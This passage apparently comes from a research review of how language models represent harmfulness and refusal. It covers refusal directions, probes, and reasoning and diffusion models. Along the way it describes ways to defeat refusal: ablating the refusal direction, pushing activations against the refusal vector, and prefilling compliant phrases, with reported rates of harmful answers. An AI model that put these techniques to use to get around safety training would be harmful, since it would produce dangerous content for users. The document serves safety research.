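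The cliff was also useful for choosing training data. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned R1-Llama on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. Harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from 32.0% to 5.0%, compared with 2.5% after training on the full set. A few hundred examples may be enough because the model already recognises harmful requests. The result is only modest support for this explanation, because small safety datasets often work well.

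It is less certain what the score measures. All the refusals in the probe's training data came from harmful requests and all the other responses came from ordinary chats, so the probe could reach its 95% accuracy by detecting a harmful topic rather than an inclination to refuse. The plateau during the thinking might then show only that the model is still processing a harmful subject.

### Whether the studies conflict

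Ri and colleagues found that refused and answered requests were easy to tell apart at the start of the thinking, harder in the middle and easy again at the end. They measured this with the ratio

J(t) = ‖μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)‖² / (spread within the two groups)

where μ_R and μ_C are the average hidden states for chains that end in refusal and in compliance. R1-Llama followed this pattern too. In the same model, then, Yin and colleagues saw the refusal signal fall at the end while Ri and colleagues saw the separation rise.

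Both can be true, because one quantity is the average refusal score and the other is the difference in scores between answered and refused requests. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 harmful requests, and all 100 have a refusal score of 0.8 during thinking. At the end, the score falls to 0.2 for the 60 it answers and rises to 0.9 for the 40 it refuses. The average drops from 0.8 to 0.48, which looks like a cliff, while the difference between the groups grows from 0 to 0.7.

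The same reasoning explains why the probe succeeds at the first token even though the refusal score drops there. The score can fall for nearly every request but by different amounts, and those differences are enough for a probe to work.

The findings of Yang and colleagues and of Yin and colleagues are harder to reconcile, because the two groups studied the same two models but traced the failures to opposite ends of the thinking. Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. Yang and colleagues averaged over all layers and used vectors from a chat model, while Yin and colleagues trained a new probe on the last layer and rescaled each text to 100 positions, so a brief dip at one token would hardly show. There may also be two weak points, since changing the model at the first token and removing the heads both reduced harmful answers. Neither experiment shows which weak point causes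 more of the failures in ordinary use.

How well aligned a model looks also depends on the requests used to test it. Qwen3 is one of the better-aligned models in the cliff study, but Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 86.9% of Ri and colleagues' requests, most of which were jailbreaks.

### Refusal and harmfulness as directions

The refusal vectors and probes rest on an earlier finding about ordinary chat models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* subtracts the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones:

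r = average h over harmful requests − average h over harmless requests

With r̂ for this vector scaled to length one, replacing every hidden state h by

h − (r̂ · h) r̂

removes whatever part of it lies along r. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then answered many of them. Adding r to the activations had the reverse effect and made the models refuse harmless requests. The direction therefore controls refusal, but its construction leaves open what it represents, because the harmful requests were also the ones the models refused.

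To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. At the last token of the user's request, the hidden states grouped by harmfulness, so harmful requests that the model answered sat near other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues also report that chat models refuse far less when those formatting tokens are missing. This agrees with Any-Depth Alignment, where inserting such tokens partway through a harmful answer was enough to restore refusals.

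Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the two directions have different effects. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The second result is harder to interpret because "No" is itself a refusal-like word, so the refusal direction may have made it more likely however the model judged the request. The first result avoids this problem and is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how a model judges a request.

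Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high, and fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal and report that it was 75% accurate on persuasion-based jailbreaks of Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

The grouping evidence may be partly an artefact of punctuation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a harm direction at the same position, the last token of the request, in 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, the request's last token explained how strongly the request scored on that direction. If harmful requests in a dataset end differently from harmless ones, a direction computed there will reflect that difference. This study used other models, and punctuation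 doesn't easily explain why the harmfulness direction changed the replies, but future comparisons should use harmful and harmless requests with matching endings.

Later studies agree that the harmfulness and refusal signals are separate but disagree about how they connect. Zhao and colleagues produced refusals by pushing along the harmfulness direction. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) added a harm direction in the middle layers of a multilingual model, but the effect disappeared before the output. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that even very large increases in harm recognition produced no refusals without the attention heads that carry refusal. The connection may depend on the layer, since *HARC* (2026) found the two directions closely aligned in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and furthest apart in the late ones.

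The idea of a single refusal direction is also a simplification. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, but steering a model along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

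Training also affects the directions. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models with matched data and different methods. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in certain layers after ordinary fine-tuning but rose gradually through the network when the training examples included reasoning about safety. A signal spread over more layers doesn't necessarily last over more tokens, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test prefilling in these results.

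### Information that a model doesn't use

Latent safety could mean that a model can recognise harm or that it can refuse, and the hidden-state evidence is much stronger for recognition. A probe that detects harm shows that the hidden states contain information about harm, but not that the model uses it, a limitation that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) identified.

The model's last step shows why. The log-odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" depend on the final hidden state h only through u · h, where u is the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. Adding a small amount ε of another direction d changes those log-odds by

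ε × (u · d)

If d is at right angles to u, the change is zero, however accurately a probe reads harmfulness along d.

The probe by Ri and colleagues has a related limitation because it reads the last layer. In a standard transformer, information passes from earlier tokens to later ones through attention inside the layers. The last layer's output at a position is used only to compute the next token's probabilities, so it isn't directly available to the rest of the thinking. Earlier layers may well hold the same information in a form that later tokens use, but a probe on the last layer can't show this.

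Experiments in other settings confirm that what a probe can read from a model's activations can differ from what the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the parts of the image containing the objects, but swapping those activations between images no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, swapping them did change the answer, although the probe could read little about the count there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a language model's activations into features. Removing features used by both the probe and the model changed the output much more often than removing features used only by the probe.

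Reblitz-Richardson applied this kind of test to refusal in OLMo-3-7B. A probe could identify moral content in the model's activations with 100% accuracy at every stage of training examined. Reblitz-Richardson then swapped increasingly large parts of the moral representation across 42 matched pairs of requests. As the swapped part grew, the model's moral judgements followed the swapped content more closely, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about that of a single harm direction. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral representation. The result comes from one model, and Llama seemed to draw on moral content more broadly.

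OLMo's refusal direction was also mostly new. Its cosine similarity with the corresponding direction in the base model was only 0.155, compared with up to about 0.07 for matched random directions. The representation of moral content, however, had formed during pretraining. Safety training therefore seems to have built most of the link from that representation to refusal in this model, not the representation itself. This supports a limited form of latent safety, in which the model represents a request as harmful but may have no working mechanism for turning that into a refusal.

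Some interventions on hidden states can change whether a model refuses. Yang and colleagues shifted R1-Llama's activations along the chat model's refusal vectors, and the share of harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from 45% to 21%. Shifting them in the opposite direction raised it to 75%. The reasoning model had kept a refusal mechanism that it often failed to use, although the reduction in harmful answers required outside intervention.

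### When "early" has two meanings

Diffusion language models begin with a response made entirely of masked positions instead of writing from left to right. At each of many steps, they predict a token for every position at once and make some of the predictions final. A token can therefore be early in the text, early in the process or both. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) separated these two meanings of "early" in the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream.

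Researchers placed a refusal phrase or a compliant phrase at various points in a 128-token response before the first step, then let the model fill in the rest. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| Where the phrase begins | LLaDA aligned, compliant phrase | Dream aligned, compliant phrase | LLaDA base, refusal phrase | Dream base, refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% | 86.3% | 66.5% |
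| 1% of the way in | 93.9% | 74.1% | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| 25% | 51.1% | 20.5% | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| 75% | 29.7% | 5.1% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

Placing a compliant phrase three-quarters of the way through the response raised LLaDA's rate of harmful answers from 1.3% to 29.7%. Diffusion models such as LLaDA generate every other token with the phrase already in place, so it can affect the text before it, which it couldn't do in a left-to-right model. The phrase's position still mattered a great deal, and by the 75% mark its effect on Dream was small.

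Wang and colleagues also found that in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers and 96% of Dream's, a refusal token ranked first at some step in at least one of the first 16 positions. The models kept such a token in only 4.1% and 2.0% of those answers, respectively. In LLaDA, the refusal signal lasted about 7 steps before unsafe answers and 21 before safe ones.

This resembles latent safety, but the test is easy to pass because a refusal token needs to rank first only once across 16 positions and many steps. The list of refusal tokens for Dream also includes "information" and "really", which appear in many harmless answers. Wang and colleagues screened the list against harmless prompts, but these were programming tasks, where such words are rare.

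Their decoding method gives a better idea of how much of the signal is usable. It fixes a refusal token early if the refusal mass at a position exceeds both a threshold and the probability of compliance tokens for three steps in a row. On HarmBench, the share of harmful answers fell from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream. Most of LLaDA's harmful answers remained, although nearly all the unsafe answers in the earlier measurement had contained a refusal signal at some point.
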